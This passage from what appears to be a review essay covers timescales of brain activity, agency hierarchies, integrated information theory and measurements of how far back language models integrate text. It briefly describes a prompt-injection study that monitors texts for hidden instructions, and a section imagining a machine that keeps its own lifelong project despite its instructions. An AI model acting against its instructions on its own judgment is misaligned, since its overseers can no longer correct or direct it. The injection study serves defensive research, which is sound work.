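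This is a problem for the claim that AI lacks the brain's timescales, because some AI systems had several timescales well before 2024. Northoff and Gouveia could answer that two or three speeds aren't a broad, scale-free range matched to the world. That may be true, but then they need to say how broad the range must be and how closely it must match the world. Otherwise no one can tell whether adding more speeds would be enough.

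Slower brain regions may serve to filter out fast details and preserve slow trends. *The Brain's Intrinsic Spatiotemporal Structure and its Potential Application in Artificial Intelligence* (Golesorkhi, 2021) suggests that each stage from the sensory regions to the core samples its input less often than the one before. As a result, a slow stage may be unable to distinguish two inputs that arrive close together. An agent made only of slow parts would have long windows but poor timing, so it would need fast parts as well.

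The dissertation leaves the main tests to future work. One is to build a deep learning model with the brain's organisation, let its structure change, and train it on natural input. Another is to test whether the brain aligns itself with its surroundings through its range of timescales, which Golesorkhi calls a probable mechanism. The same idea underlies Northoff and Gouveia's account of a point of view. Artificial networks are well suited to testing it, because an experimenter can change τ while keeping the network's size and training data the same. If networks with more timescales coped better with changing surroundings, this would be evidence that the timescales themselves help, although it wouldn't show that the networks had subjectivity.

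In *Augmenting Human Selves Through Artificial Agents* (2022), Northoff, Friston and five co-authors propose agents that would extend what people can do. They combine layered timescales with Friston's free energy principle, according to which living things act and revise their beliefs so as to keep a quantity called free energy low. The formula is

F = E_q[−ln p(s, ψ | m)] − H[q(ψ)]

Here s is what the agent senses, ψ is the hidden state of the world, m is the agent's model and q is its belief about ψ. E_q is an average weighted by that belief, and H is the belief's entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is about ψ.

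Suppose an agent receives a satellite picture that may show smoke. In its model, the probability of smoke in the picture together with a real fire is 0.3, and the probability of smoke without a fire is 0.1. If the picture shows smoke and the agent becomes certain that there is a fire, F is about 1.20. If it gives a fire a probability of 50 percent, F is about 1.06. F is lowest, at about 0.92, when the agent gives a fire a probability of 75 percent, which is also the correct answer by probability theory (0.3 divided by 0.4). The formula does not specify how long the agent must hold information. The agent could reach the best answer from the latest picture alone, so the layered timescales are a separate part of the proposal, supported by separate reasons.

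Wildfires illustrate those reasons. The 2022 proposal refers to the Australian fires of 2019–20 and to a pattern of sea temperatures in the Indian Ocean that brings dry weather to Australia. Extreme versions of this pattern used to occur about every 20 years, while satellites can provide images of burnt land every day. An agent that combined both kinds of information could help people predict fires in ways they can't on their own.

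However, an agent can represent a slow process without being slow itself. A forecasting program could store sixty years of sea temperatures in a table and process them in a second. Combining old and new data in this way may be useful, but it doesn't require the slow activity that the ACW measures.

The 2022 proposal doesn't aim to give these agents a self. Northoff and his co-authors say an agent can help people without being conscious or having a sense of self, just as a vacuum cleaner can clean a floor without being conscious. Yet the wildfire agent would cover a wider range of timescales than people do. If sharing more timescales with the world extends a point of view, as Northoff and Gouveia later claimed, the agent would satisfy that part of their account better than a human does. Most people would still want to know much more about the agent before attributing subjectivity to it.

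### A purpose that lasts a lifetime

*On a Possible Basis for Metaphysical Self-Development in Natural and Artificial Systems* (White, 2022) links timescales to something closer to agency. White wants to explain the sense of a constant "I", as opposed to the versions of "me" that appear at work, at home or in the gym. Drawing on the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, White identifies the "I" with a lifelong project, or vocation. A person imagines a situation worth bringing about and feels drawn to it, even if they never reach it.

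White locates this project in the part of the default mode network (DMN) that deals with value. One study cited in support found that one part of the network responds to how good or bad an imagined event would be, and another to how vivid it is. The DMN also becomes more separate from the networks used in tasks during adolescence, and White proposes that this separation lets young people form ideals that don't depend on their immediate circumstances. As with Mumford's argument about children, the match in ages is weak evidence. The study of imagined events is more specific, but judging whether an event would be pleasant is very different from adopting a purpose for life.

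The proposal describes the project as an "attractor", a state that a system tends to move towards from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. White thinks engineers could give each level of a recurrent network a different timescale, so that the upper levels represented things that stay the same across situations, such as moral principles. The network's overall aim would emerge during a period of development modelled on adolescence. White argues that if this succeeded, people would have to consider whether robots with such networks should have rights.

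This is closer to Bratman's planning agency than Northoff and Gouveia's argument is, because the project guides later choices and rules some out. White emphasizes moments when a person says "I will not do that" and resists what others expect. Swanepoel's criterion of norm violation also gives weight to such resistance. A machine that kept to its own project despite its instructions might be a conscientious objector or a danger, depending on the project.

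Long timescales can't explain the difference between a project and a fixed setting. A programmer can give a thermostat a target that never changes, and that target will be more constant than any human ideal. White adds that the aim should develop through the system's own history and give other activities their value. To find out whether a machine had such an aim, researchers would need to follow its development and observe whether it kept to the aim when doing so required sacrifices.

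## Formal models and simulations of history-dependent systems

Bratman's plans, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's accessible history and White's lifelong project all require an agent's past to affect what it does now, but none of these accounts specifies exactly how. A modeler has to decide what information the system stores, how it uses that information, and which parts of the system can change.

### Three classes of information processing

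*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, by Brett Kagan and colleagues, sorts systems by how they turn inputs into outputs. The team looks at this mechanism because it considers behaviour alone a poor guide to agency. It argues that a system can imitate an agent without working like one, and that bad luck can make the best poker player lose.

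A Class I system has no memory. Its output R at time t is

R(t) = a(t) I(t) + noise

where I is the input and a is the gain, the number by which the system multiplies the input. The gain may drift, but never in response to the input. Apart from the noise, anyone who knew the gain could work out the input from the output. Kagan's team puts simple reflexes and ordinary resistors in this class.

A Class II system follows

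R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise

where T is a transformation that can discard information, so one can't always recover the input. The response can also depend on an internal state left behind by earlier inputs. The transformation itself stays the same however long the system runs.

A Class III system changes its transformation as it goes along:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise

T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)

After each response, the system uses the rule G to update T, taking that response into account, so it may transform the next input differently. The paper's examples include biological neural networks and artificial recurrent networks. A system belongs to the highest class that any part of it reaches.

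Kagan and colleagues hold that agency requires Class III processing, but that such processing isn't enough for agency. They are right not to claim more. A radio with automatic volume control turns itself down after a loud passage, so its past output changes how it treats the next input, yet nobody thinks it is an agent. (The paper is less cautious where it suggests that this sort of adaptivity is a "minimal expression of agency", which would give the radio a little agency.)

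The classes also don't reflect how far back the past matters. A calendar program that issues a reminder set five years ago is Class II because it has a stored entry and a fixed rule. A receptor in the eye that adjusts to bright light within seconds would be Class III.

### A switch and two memristors

The team simulated one device from each class. Its Class I example, a "thermostatic switch", multiplies the input by one of two fixed gains, and an external clock alternates between them. The model doesn't measure or respond to temperature. A real on/off thermostat fits Class I badly because its output is the same at 15 degrees as at 16, so nobody could recover the temperature from it. The paper lists on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same kind of device, under Class II.

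The Class II example is a memristor, whose resistance depends on an internal state η:

resistance = R_off (1 − η) + R_on η

Here R_off and R_on are the highest and lowest resistance the device can have. The state changes according to

dη/dt = (R_off / β) × current − αη

where β sets how strongly the current moves the state and α sets how quickly the state fades. If α is 0.1 per second and the voltage stops, η halves about every 7 seconds. The memristor is therefore like imaginary region A, which kept a fixed fraction of its activity from one moment to the next.

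For Class III, the team added slow adjustments to the memristor. One changes the amplitude of the incoming signal according to how variable the internal state has recently been. The other shifts the signal's baseline, b:

db/dt = γ (η* − η̄)

where η̄ is the recent average of the internal state, η* is a target value and γ sets the speed of the adjustment. When the average is below the target, b rises. A heating controller can hold a room at a set temperature in the same way. So part of what lifts this device into Class III is, in effect, a thermostat for its own internal state, with a target that the modellers chose.

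To compare the devices, Kagan and colleagues fed each one a signal that rose and fell smoothly, and plotted output against input. The thermostatic switch produced two straight lines, one for each gain. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop in every cycle, because the current at a given voltage depended on earlier input. The adaptive memristor also traced a loop, but the loop moved and changed shape over the last 50 seconds of the simulation. They take a loop as a sign of memory and a moving loop as a sign of adaptation.

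They add that a loop doesn't show how much a device retains or for how long, and suggest measuring autocorrelation for that purpose. But autocorrelation couldn't distinguish region A from region B, which retained nothing. A moving loop wouldn't identify an unknown device as Class III either, because the gain of a Class I device may drift for outside reasons, such as a component warming up. To rule this out, one could give two copies of the device different inputs and see whether the copies drift apart.

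In another test, the input's frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 hertz while the team estimated the gain in successive 4-second windows. The ordinary memristor's gain settled to a constant, while the adaptive one's climbed. But the estimated gain of some devices with fixed rules would also change in this test. A low-pass filter, which the paper lists under Class II, lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. If its cutoff were 1 hertz, the estimated gain would fall from about 0.99 to about 0.01 during the sweep, even though the filter itself had not changed. The timing measurements are more convincing because the input was a steady square wave. The ordinary memristor's lag behind this input stayed constant, while the adaptive one's kept growing.

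### Where the state ends and the rule begins

The hierarchy has a more basic difficulty, which better measurements wouldn't remove. A hypothetical device stores a number, g, which starts at 2. It multiplies each input by g, and if the result is more than 5, it halves g. An input of 3 produces 6, so g drops to 1, and the next input of 3 produces only 3.

This device can be accurately described as either Class III or Class II. It is Class III if we describe its rule as changing from "double the input" to "leave the input alone", and Class II if we describe its rule as always being "multiply the input by g, and halve g if the result is more than 5", with only the stored number g changing. Both descriptions predict the same outputs.

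Any Class III system can be redescribed in the same way. If T_t is counted as part of the system's state, the system follows one unchanging rule, which is to apply the stored transformation and then update it by G. The paper itself calls the transformation "a state variable". It keeps the ordinary memristor in Class II because the form and parameters of its equations are fixed while η varies. But the form and parameters of the adaptive memristor's equations are also fixed, and only η, the amplitude, the baseline and the running averages vary.

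Similarly, Dohmatob and colleagues point out that a process with memory becomes memoryless if one redefines its present state to include past episodes. Whether a system has a memory, a changing rule or neither therefore depends partly on how one describes it.

The problem matters for recurrent networks. A simple one follows

h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

where x is the input, h is the network's activity, W and U are its connection strengths (its weights), and tanh is a function that keeps the activity between −1 and 1. Engineers often freeze the weights after training. By the reasoning that the paper applies to the ordinary memristor, a frozen network is Class II, because W and U are fixed and only h varies. Yet the paper lists recurrent networks under Class III, without specifying whether their weights can change.

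Someone could defend the listing by arguing that h is part of the rule because it determines how the network treats the next input, but the same argument applies to the ordinary memristor's η. A large enough frozen network could also closely imitate the adaptive memristor by holding the amplitude and the baseline in its activity. Kagan and colleagues want to describe systems with the same informational properties in the same terms, whatever they are made of, so they should put the imitation in the same class as the original. Either the frozen network and the adaptive memristor both belong in Class II, or all three systems belong in Class III.

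One way out of this could be to count quantities that change slowly as the rule and quantities that change quickly as the state. This fits the adaptive memristor, whose adjustments are slower than η. The hierarchy would then depend on timescales, as the temporal criterion for agency does. But someone would have to choose a cutoff between slow and fast, and a system with many speeds, such as a brain, would have no obvious one. Another option is to count only connection strengths as the rule. An AI model that updates its weights in use would then be easy to place, but the hierarchy would no longer ignore what systems are made of.

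It is probably best to use a measure that doesn't depend on whether one calls stored information a state or a rule. One way is to give copies of a system different histories, then give them all the same input and compare their responses. Varying when the histories differ shows how far back the past affects the response.

Kagan and colleagues think that Class III qualities are probably necessary for the capacities that give something moral status, but they deny that even Class III agency confers such status by itself. In their view, moral status requires conscious agency. They hope the framework will help researchers investigate AI and living neural cultures, where it is hard to infer intentions from behaviour.

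### Integration across parts

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, offers a different measure, called Φ (phi). *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) describes Φ as the extent to which a system's constraints on itself cannot be reduced to those of its parts. The calculation starts with the probability of moving from each possible state of the system to each of the others in one step. These probabilities determine how much the present state constrains the state just before and the state just after. One then divides the system, treats the connections across the divide as noise, and repeats the calculation. Φ reflects the division that makes the least difference. If some division makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system can be reduced to its parts.

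The word "integration" is misleading here because it refers to a system's parts, not to time. For example, two switches, A and B, might each update once a second. If each switch copies its own last position, cutting A off from B changes nothing, so the pair has a Φ of zero. If each copies the other's last position, the cut removes their influence on each other, so Φ is above zero. Both pairs can preserve the same two bits for years. Φ therefore doesn't measure how long a system retains information, and it doesn't correspond to any of the four senses of temporal integration.

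The calculation depends on the length of each time step. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a simulated agent that moves left or right along the bottom of a grid to catch falling blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those 4 or 5 units wide. It responds correctly to 97.7 percent of the blocks. Its "brain" can be described coarsely, as two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements, or finely, as 72 simple logic gates that update four times for each update of the coarse elements.

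Φ was higher at the coarse level, where the three hidden elements all influence one another. Within each element, the gates mostly pass signals in one direction. According to IIT, a system exists as a whole at the level where Φ is highest. On this approach, an agent's own timescale is the length of the steps in which it best constrains itself, not how long it can remember.

Another set of simulations comes closer to measuring temporal integration. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved similar agents for 30,000 generations, selecting those that caught and avoided the right blocks. In the easiest condition, agents with two sensors had to catch blocks 1 unit wide and avoid blocks 3 units wide. In the second, agents did the same task with only one sensor, so they had to work out a block's width from a sequence of readings. In the third, agents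 had two sensors but faced four block sizes.

The team then traced the causes of an agent's movement back one step at a time, for up to 15 steps, by calculating what would have happened if the sensors and hidden elements had been in other states. Agents from the two harder conditions had longer and more complex chains of causes. In the one-sensor condition, a larger share of the causal strength also came from inside the agent rather than from its sensors.

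These results show that selection can favour agents whose actions have longer internal histories when a task requires memory, but not that such agents have a higher degree of agency. The agents with the shortest chains had the easiest task and were the best at it. The main comparison used only the 11 of 50 one-sensor populations that reached a success rate of 80 percent, so the long chains belong to the minority that solved the problem. Juel and colleagues also acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether the cause of a cause is itself a cause.

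Both teams use ideas from IIT to study agency without deciding whether their simulated agents are conscious. Juel and colleagues suggest one could define an agent as a system that sets and maintains its own causal borders and can perform actions that originate within it. The mathematics of IIT would help test both parts of this definition. One could go further and treat Φ as a measure of agency rather than consciousness. That would avoid an intractable question about experience, but it would also remove the original reason for choosing Φ, since the theory's proponents derive it from axioms about what conscious experience is like. Someone who uses Φ for agency alone needs a separate argument that an agent has to be an irreducible whole.

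Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, takes the opposite approach and proposes using IIT because of its link with consciousness. The theory would be used to monitor the experience of agency, such as the feeling that one's actions are one's own, in future AI systems.

### Unfolding a network

Activity in a feedforward network never loops back, so the network's Φ is zero however capable it is. *Consciousness* (2014), an exposition of IIT, accepts that feedforward networks that recognise faces or cats do so unconsciously. It adds that a feedforward network can approximate the input-output behaviour of any network with feedback over a limited number of steps, although it usually needs many more nodes.

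For example, a single recurrent unit can track whether it has received an odd or even number of clicks by flipping its state at every click. Unfolding it over three time steps requires three copies of the unit. The first copy receives the first input and passes its result to the second, which combines it with the second input and passes the result to the third. The final answer is the same as the recurrent unit's, although no signal travels back to an earlier copy. Covering a day at 1,000 steps a second would require 86.4 million copies.

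Doerig and colleagues used this equivalence to argue against IIT, in what is known as the unfolding argument. As *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains, the theory ties consciousness to a causal structure that needn't affect behaviour. Researchers, however, rely on behaviour, such as people's reports, to find out what people are conscious of. If a recurrent network and its unfolded copy give identical reports, no experiment based on behaviour could show that only one of them is conscious.

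According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), critics have since challenged the argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. The paper also discusses recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback in the brain. That theory is compatible with a functional view of the mind if "recurrent" describes an algorithm rather than a particular arrangement of causes. On the algorithmic reading, the unfolded click counter could still qualify as recurrent, because each copy performs the same operation on the previous copy's result.

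The argument works differently for agency because we can inspect the two networks and see that only one has feedback, without relying on a system's reports. But if agency means acting in pursuit of goals, it is hard to see why the feedback should matter. Suppose one robot tends a greenhouse for a day, and a second robot with an unfolded copy of the first one's network does exactly the same. Anyone who denied that the second robot is an agent would need a reason other than what it achieved and how it responded to problems.

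The unfolded network still combines information from different times. Its answer depends on all three clicks, so something must hold the earlier ones, or their results, until the last one arrives. Temporal integration therefore doesn't require feedback. But the unfolded network can handle only three clicks, while the recurrent unit can keep counting. A test within that limit can't reveal the difference.

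### Rehearsal between actions

Dohmatob and colleagues' model of the default mode network (DMN), in which the network practises during idle moments by replaying experience, gives the past yet another role. The agent in the model tries to maximise

G = R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …

where R_0 is the reward it receives now, R_1 the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how far ahead it looks. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its value if γ is 0.9, and for about 90 percent if γ is 0.99.

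The agent stores each experience as a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. When it replays an experience, it moves its estimate of the action's value towards

reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

Suppose an animal once turned left in a corridor and reached a small room, where it found nothing. On another day it entered the same room from elsewhere, opened a box and found food worth 10. All its values start at zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the animal adopts each new estimate in full, replaying the memory of opening the box raises the value of that action to 10. Replaying the memory of the corridor then raises the value of turning left to 9. This gives the animal a reason to turn left, even though it has never gone from the corridor to the food.

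This is clearly temporal integration, since two events from different days jointly determine a later choice. It doesn't require slow brain activity or a long integration window, because the agent stores the experiences in memory and the lessons in its values. If the default mode network (DMN) works like this, it could contribute to long-range action even though its ongoing activity stops correlating with its past activity within seconds. That would help repair the argument about agency, but it would also mean that intrinsic timescales were the wrong thing to measure.

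The model assigns parts of the task to different regions. The hippocampus would supply the replayed episodes, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex would estimate values, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, above it, would help select actions. There is good evidence for replay in the hippocampus. In rats, place cells, which are neurons that fire at particular locations, repeat their firing sequences after a task and again before the next attempt. In mice, artificially triggering a spatial memory during sleep changed what the animals chose when they woke up.

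The evidence for the rest of the network is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues used brain scans of 9,932 people to predict the size of the nucleus accumbens, which is important for reward, from the sizes of the DMN's regions. The predictions accounted for 11 percent of the variation on the left side of the brain and 14 percent on the right. This suggests some connection between the network and reward, but a region's size does not show whether the region rehearses actions.

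The clinical cases fit the model reasonably well. K.C., who had lost much of his hippocampus, discounted future money normally, which he could have done using values he had learned before his accident. People with similar damage never developed a preference for the better decks in the Iowa Gambling Task, as expected if they couldn't replay their recent draws. However, they might fail simply because they can't remember the draws, whether or not healthy people replay them offline. A stronger test, which Dohmatob's team proposes, would be to disrupt parts of the DMN's cortex while an animal weighs its options. The team also predicts that stress, age and impulsiveness will change how far ahead people look, with corresponding changes in the brain.

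Offline replay would be easy to look for in a machine, because the idea in the model comes from machine learning. Deep Q-learning, a method used to train programs to play Atari games, stores past experiences and trains on random samples of them. If replay is what the default mode network (DMN) contributes to agency, some game-playing programs already have a version of it.

### Systems that make their own constraints

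In most of these models, the designer decides in advance which quantities the system has and what can happen to them. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask how to represent a living thing's extension in time without relying on a fixed rule of this kind. They start from the fact that an organism must keep rebuilding itself. Enzymes and membranes control which reactions occur in a cell, but they decay, and the cell must replace them while it still can. Because these constraints act, decay and return at different speeds, the organism can exist only as a process in time.

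On this basis they distinguish four conditions. A system is autonomous when it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed when its behaviour is biased towards keeping it viable. It becomes an agent when it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its interactions with the environment accordingly. It is open-ended when it also changes which variables and norms define its future. They deny that the four conditions form an evolutionary ladder.

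Although one could still, in principle, treat every molecule of a cell as part of its state and the laws of physics as its fixed rule, no one could usefully list the variables in advance for a lineage of cells that may evolve a receptor for a chemical their ancestors couldn't detect. This makes "the rule changes" a more substantial claim than it is in Kagan's hierarchy, where a modeller can make a changing rule fixed by redrawing a boundary. It also means that long memory alone is weak evidence of agency. A file can last for decades without doing anything to maintain itself, whereas a cell has to replace its vital enzymes in time to survive.

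Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for a loop in which a system compresses its many small-scale states into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain what the small parts do. When the bacterium *E. coli* detects a rise in temperature, for example, it turns down genes for respiration before oxygen becomes scarce, because the two changes have usually gone together. Horibe and Suzuki call the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state it reaches the internal gap, which the system can use to correct itself.

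Horibe and Suzuki assess the agency of a range of systems, partly by whether each has a loop that combines compression and feedback. A rolling stone has no such loop. The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, has feedback but compresses nothing. Large language models have both, but Horibe and Suzuki do not count them as agents because engineers designed their organisation to meet external objectives. Bacteria have minimal agency because their organisation serves to keep them alive. Humans have the most agency, partly because their long-term commitments and the stories they tell about themselves change how they behave.

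Horibe and Suzuki propose distinguishing an agent's own organisation from an observer's description of it by changing the environment and seeing whether the system reorganises in ways that no fixed model predicts. The result would depend on how good the observer's model was, so a poorly understood machine could look like an agent. They accept that an observer might in theory capture a system's dynamics completely, and insist that agency ultimately depends on where the system's constraints came from, not on how hard the system is to predict.

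That requirement is hard to reconcile with the premise that only function counts. If engineers assembled an exact copy of a bacterium, it would feed, repair itself and swim away from harmful chemicals like the original, but its organisation would have come from a design. If its origin disqualifies it, no test of what it does could reveal this. If it qualifies because it now keeps itself going, then being designed isn't enough to exclude language models, and the question is whether anything they do sustains their own organisation. Horibe and Suzuki's advice to engineers suits the second answer better, since they recommend building systems that must maintain themselves to persist.

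## Experiments on how far back AI models integrate information

Researchers can easily give copies of an AI model different histories and then the same input. They can run the same network on two texts that differ by one word and record every value inside it, so any difference in its later activity must come from that word. This is hard to do with people, because someone who has heard one version of a story may still remember it when they hear the other.

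### Three ways to carry the past forward

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. To process a new token, the model uses a mechanism called attention, which compares that token with stored information about earlier tokens in the context window and draws most on those that match best. In principle, a token 5,000 places back is as available as one 5 places back, as long as both are in the window. When the session ends and the software discards the text, the model retains nothing from it, because its weights haven't changed.

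A recurrent network has no such record of each token. It carries forward a state of fixed size and updates it at every step. In a common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), each memory cell c follows

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t c̃_t

where c̃ is the new content, and f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1 that the network sets according to the current word and its own previous activity. If f stayed at 0.9, the old content would fade as in imaginary region A. If a word sets f to 0, the cell loses its old content at once.

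State-space models also carry a fixed-size state. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) describes one such model, Mamba, which models its state as changing continuously, with the length of each time step, Δ, depending on the input. In the simplest case, the state keeps a fraction e^(−Δ) of its old value, so a step of 0.1 keeps 90 percent and a step of 2 keeps 14 percent. Like an LSTM, Mamba has to compress or overwrite old information as the text grows, and its state is lost when the session ends unless the software saves it.

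A network's weights can also change while it is in use. Suppose a single weight w predicts a number y from a number x, and moves towards the right answer after each example:

new w = w + η (y − wx) x

If w starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the pair x = 1, y = 2 occurs twice, w becomes 1 and then 1.5. The weight still reflects the examples after they are gone. Some recent architectures train part of the network in roughly this way on the text they are processing. The effect lasts until later examples overwrite it. It continues after the session only if the software saves the new weights and doesn't restore the old ones.

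A model that learns during use therefore doesn't necessarily integrate information over a long period. When x is always 1, the formula reduces to (1 − η)w + ηy, which is the rule for a slow unit in a recurrent network. With η at 0.5, each new example halves the effect of the earlier ones. As with the devices in Kagan's hierarchy, calling w a weight or a state doesn't change how long earlier examples affect it.

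### New beginnings for old sentences

Christopher Honey, who had worked on the shuffled-story experiments, later applied the approach to AI. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) studied an LSTM that predicts the next word. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by a comma and "and". The network processed each sentence as it appears in the novel, and then with the first part replaced by passages from elsewhere in the book. For each unit in the upper layer, the team measured how many words into the unchanged second part the difference between the two runs took to fall halfway.

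About 70 percent of the 635 units had a timescale under 3 words, and about 13 percent had one over 7 words. A few still showed a large difference after 20 words. At an ordinary speaking pace, 7 words take about 3 seconds, so most units' timescales were far shorter than the paragraphs to which the default mode network (DMN) is sensitive.

When a full stop separated the two parts, most units barely depended on what came before it. The Wikipedia text used to test the network consisted of unrelated sentences, and if the training text was similar, it made sense for the network to learn to discard earlier context at a full stop. The measured window therefore reflected the text as well as the architecture.

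When Chien and colleagues removed ten of the slowest units, which they call integrators, predictions got worse only for the last words of sentences, where there is the most earlier context to draw on. Removing nine densely connected "controller" units made predictions worse throughout the sentence. They compare these controllers with the brain's highly connected core, which includes parts of the DMN. The comparison is fragile, because in two other recurrent networks they again found few slow units, but no matching relationship between a unit's timescale and its connections.

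### Swapping single words in a transformer

It wasn't obvious that a transformer would have an integration window shorter than its context window, since attention can reach every stored token. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured this in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They gave it 600-word passages, swapped one word for another plausible one, and recorded how much each unit's response changed at that word and at later ones. Averaged over many swaps, the influence of a word Δ places back, as a share of the influence of the current word, was close to

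c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The first term is a power law, which falls more and more slowly. The second is an exponential, which soon becomes negligible. The number c, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them, and a and b set how fast each falls.

Deeper layers had longer windows. The typical value of c rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh, and both rates of decline, a and b, dropped. With values close to those in the earliest layers (c = 0.11, a = 1, b = 4.4), a word 10 places back has about 1 percent of the current word's influence, and a word 100 places back has about 0.1 percent. With values close to those in later layers (c = 0.25, a = 0.5, b = 0.7), the figures are about 8 percent and 2.5 percent.

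A window of this shape has no natural cutoff. With the later-layer values, influence drops below a half within 2 words, below 5 percent after about 24 words and below 2 percent after about 155, and any of these could be reported as the window's length. A test of agency that required integration over "extended periods" would therefore need a stated threshold. A threshold of a half, as in ACW-50, would make the window in GPT-2's deeper layers look almost as short as in its early ones.

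Windows in the later layers also partly followed the structure of the text. When Skrill and Norman-Haignere strung together 12-word sentences without punctuation, a word's influence dropped where one sentence ended and the next began. They found no larger drop between paragraphs, but the paragraphs, which ChatGPT had written, didn't always change the subject. The lengthening of windows across layers and the drop between sentences both appeared in two other language models.

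In an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the integration windows were flat apart from a peak at the current word, so a word 500 places back affected the response as much as a word 5 places back. Training improved GPT-2 partly by teaching it to ignore some of these earlier words. A test that ranked systems by the length of their integration windows would therefore place the untrained network above the trained one.

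The shuffling test from brain imaging gives a similar ordering of layers. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) applied it to a network with a brain-inspired memory. Fine scrambling of the input changed the responses of both early and later layers, while coarser scrambling changed only those of later layers. The stretch of input that influenced a layer's response grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

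### An autocorrelation window for language models

The autocorrelation window (ACW) also has a counterpart in AI. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a layer's activations were, on average, at positions a given distance apart in a text. They tested five language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. In all five, the total autocorrelation rose with depth, so activations in deep layers changed more slowly along the text than those in shallow layers.

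To find out what was changing slowly, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features in deeper layers tended to stay active over more tokens in a row. This increase largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, so it doesn't only reflect deeper features being active more often. Part of the autocorrelation came from a component that stays constant throughout each text. Without this component, autocorrelation stopped rising about halfway through the layers.

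Removing one persistent feature from the activations lowered the autocorrelation by 3 to 13 percent, depending on the model, and removing a brief one lowered it by less than 1 percent. This shows what the correlation consists of, but not that information passes from one position to the next, because the researchers edited the recorded activations without letting the model respond to the change. A layer could also work out the topic afresh at every position from the last few words. Its activity would then change slowly because the topic changes slowly, as in imaginary region B. Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open whether layers with longer correlations also pass on the effects of a change over longer distances. The word-swap results make this plausible, since windows and autocorrelation both grow with depth, but the two teams studied different models.

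A single ACW value may also be misleading. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), the autocorrelation of a language model's activations differs noticeably between early and late positions in a text, so an ACW calculated from the opening of a document would not describe the end.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a separate timescale for each feature. They first compared ordinary documents with sequences of sentences taken from different documents. After a feature became active, its trace faded more slowly in the ordinary documents, so its persistence depended partly on the continuity of the text. They then built an autoencoder in which each feature has a running state that fades like a slow unit in a recurrent network. The state keeps a fraction λ of its old value at each token, and the autoencoder learns a separate λ for each feature.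 When λ is 0.999, the maximum allowed, half of a past activation remains after about 690 tokens. Most features were fast and a few were very slow, much as in the LSTM of 2020. A simple classifier using only the slowest features identified a text's subject almost as well as one using features chosen for that purpose.

The running state is part of the measuring instrument, and the language model itself has no slowly fading units of this kind. So a high λ shows that a feature's past helps to reconstruct the model's present activity, which is a fact about what that activity contains. Luo and colleagues also did a case study of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model is processing. They had a model monitor long texts for such instructions. The slow features still carried traces of an injection long after it occurred, and altering those features changed the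 model's verdict.

### Accepting a long text and using it

The integration window measured in a model can be far shorter than its context window, which is the capacity its developers set. Showing that a model uses earlier text requires showing that the text improves what the model does, because text can influence a model's output without being used, as it does in the untrained GPT-2.

Chien and colleagues cite an early test of this kind, in which Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) disrupted the earlier text and measured how much worse an LSTM became at predicting the next word. Up to 200 tokens of context improved its predictions, but word order mattered only within the last 50. Beyond those 50, the network seems to have used roughly which words had appeared, but not the meaning of the sentences they formed.

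*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that transformers with a context window of 1,024 tokens predicted tokens better the more text came before them. The improvement roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the preceding text cuts the error by the same proportion. More context kept helping, but the thousandth token added much less than the tenth. During training, the models learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones.

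Tests of much longer contexts often ask a model to retrieve one item from far back. *VORT* (2026) proposes a memory that fades as a power law and compares it with one that fades exponentially. When the item was more than 2,000 positions back, the power-law memory was right 82.7 percent of the time and the exponential one 58.4 percent. The difference was smaller on natural prose, where the errors in contexts of more than 4,096 tokens were 1.56 bits per character for the power-law memory and 1.68 for the exponential one. These are small experiments by the people proposing the method, but they suggest that how a memory fades matters as well as its size. Such tests also need controls, since some words are easier to retrieve than others. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) makes each word equally likely to appear at every position, so that an advantage for early or late items must come from their place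 in the sequence.

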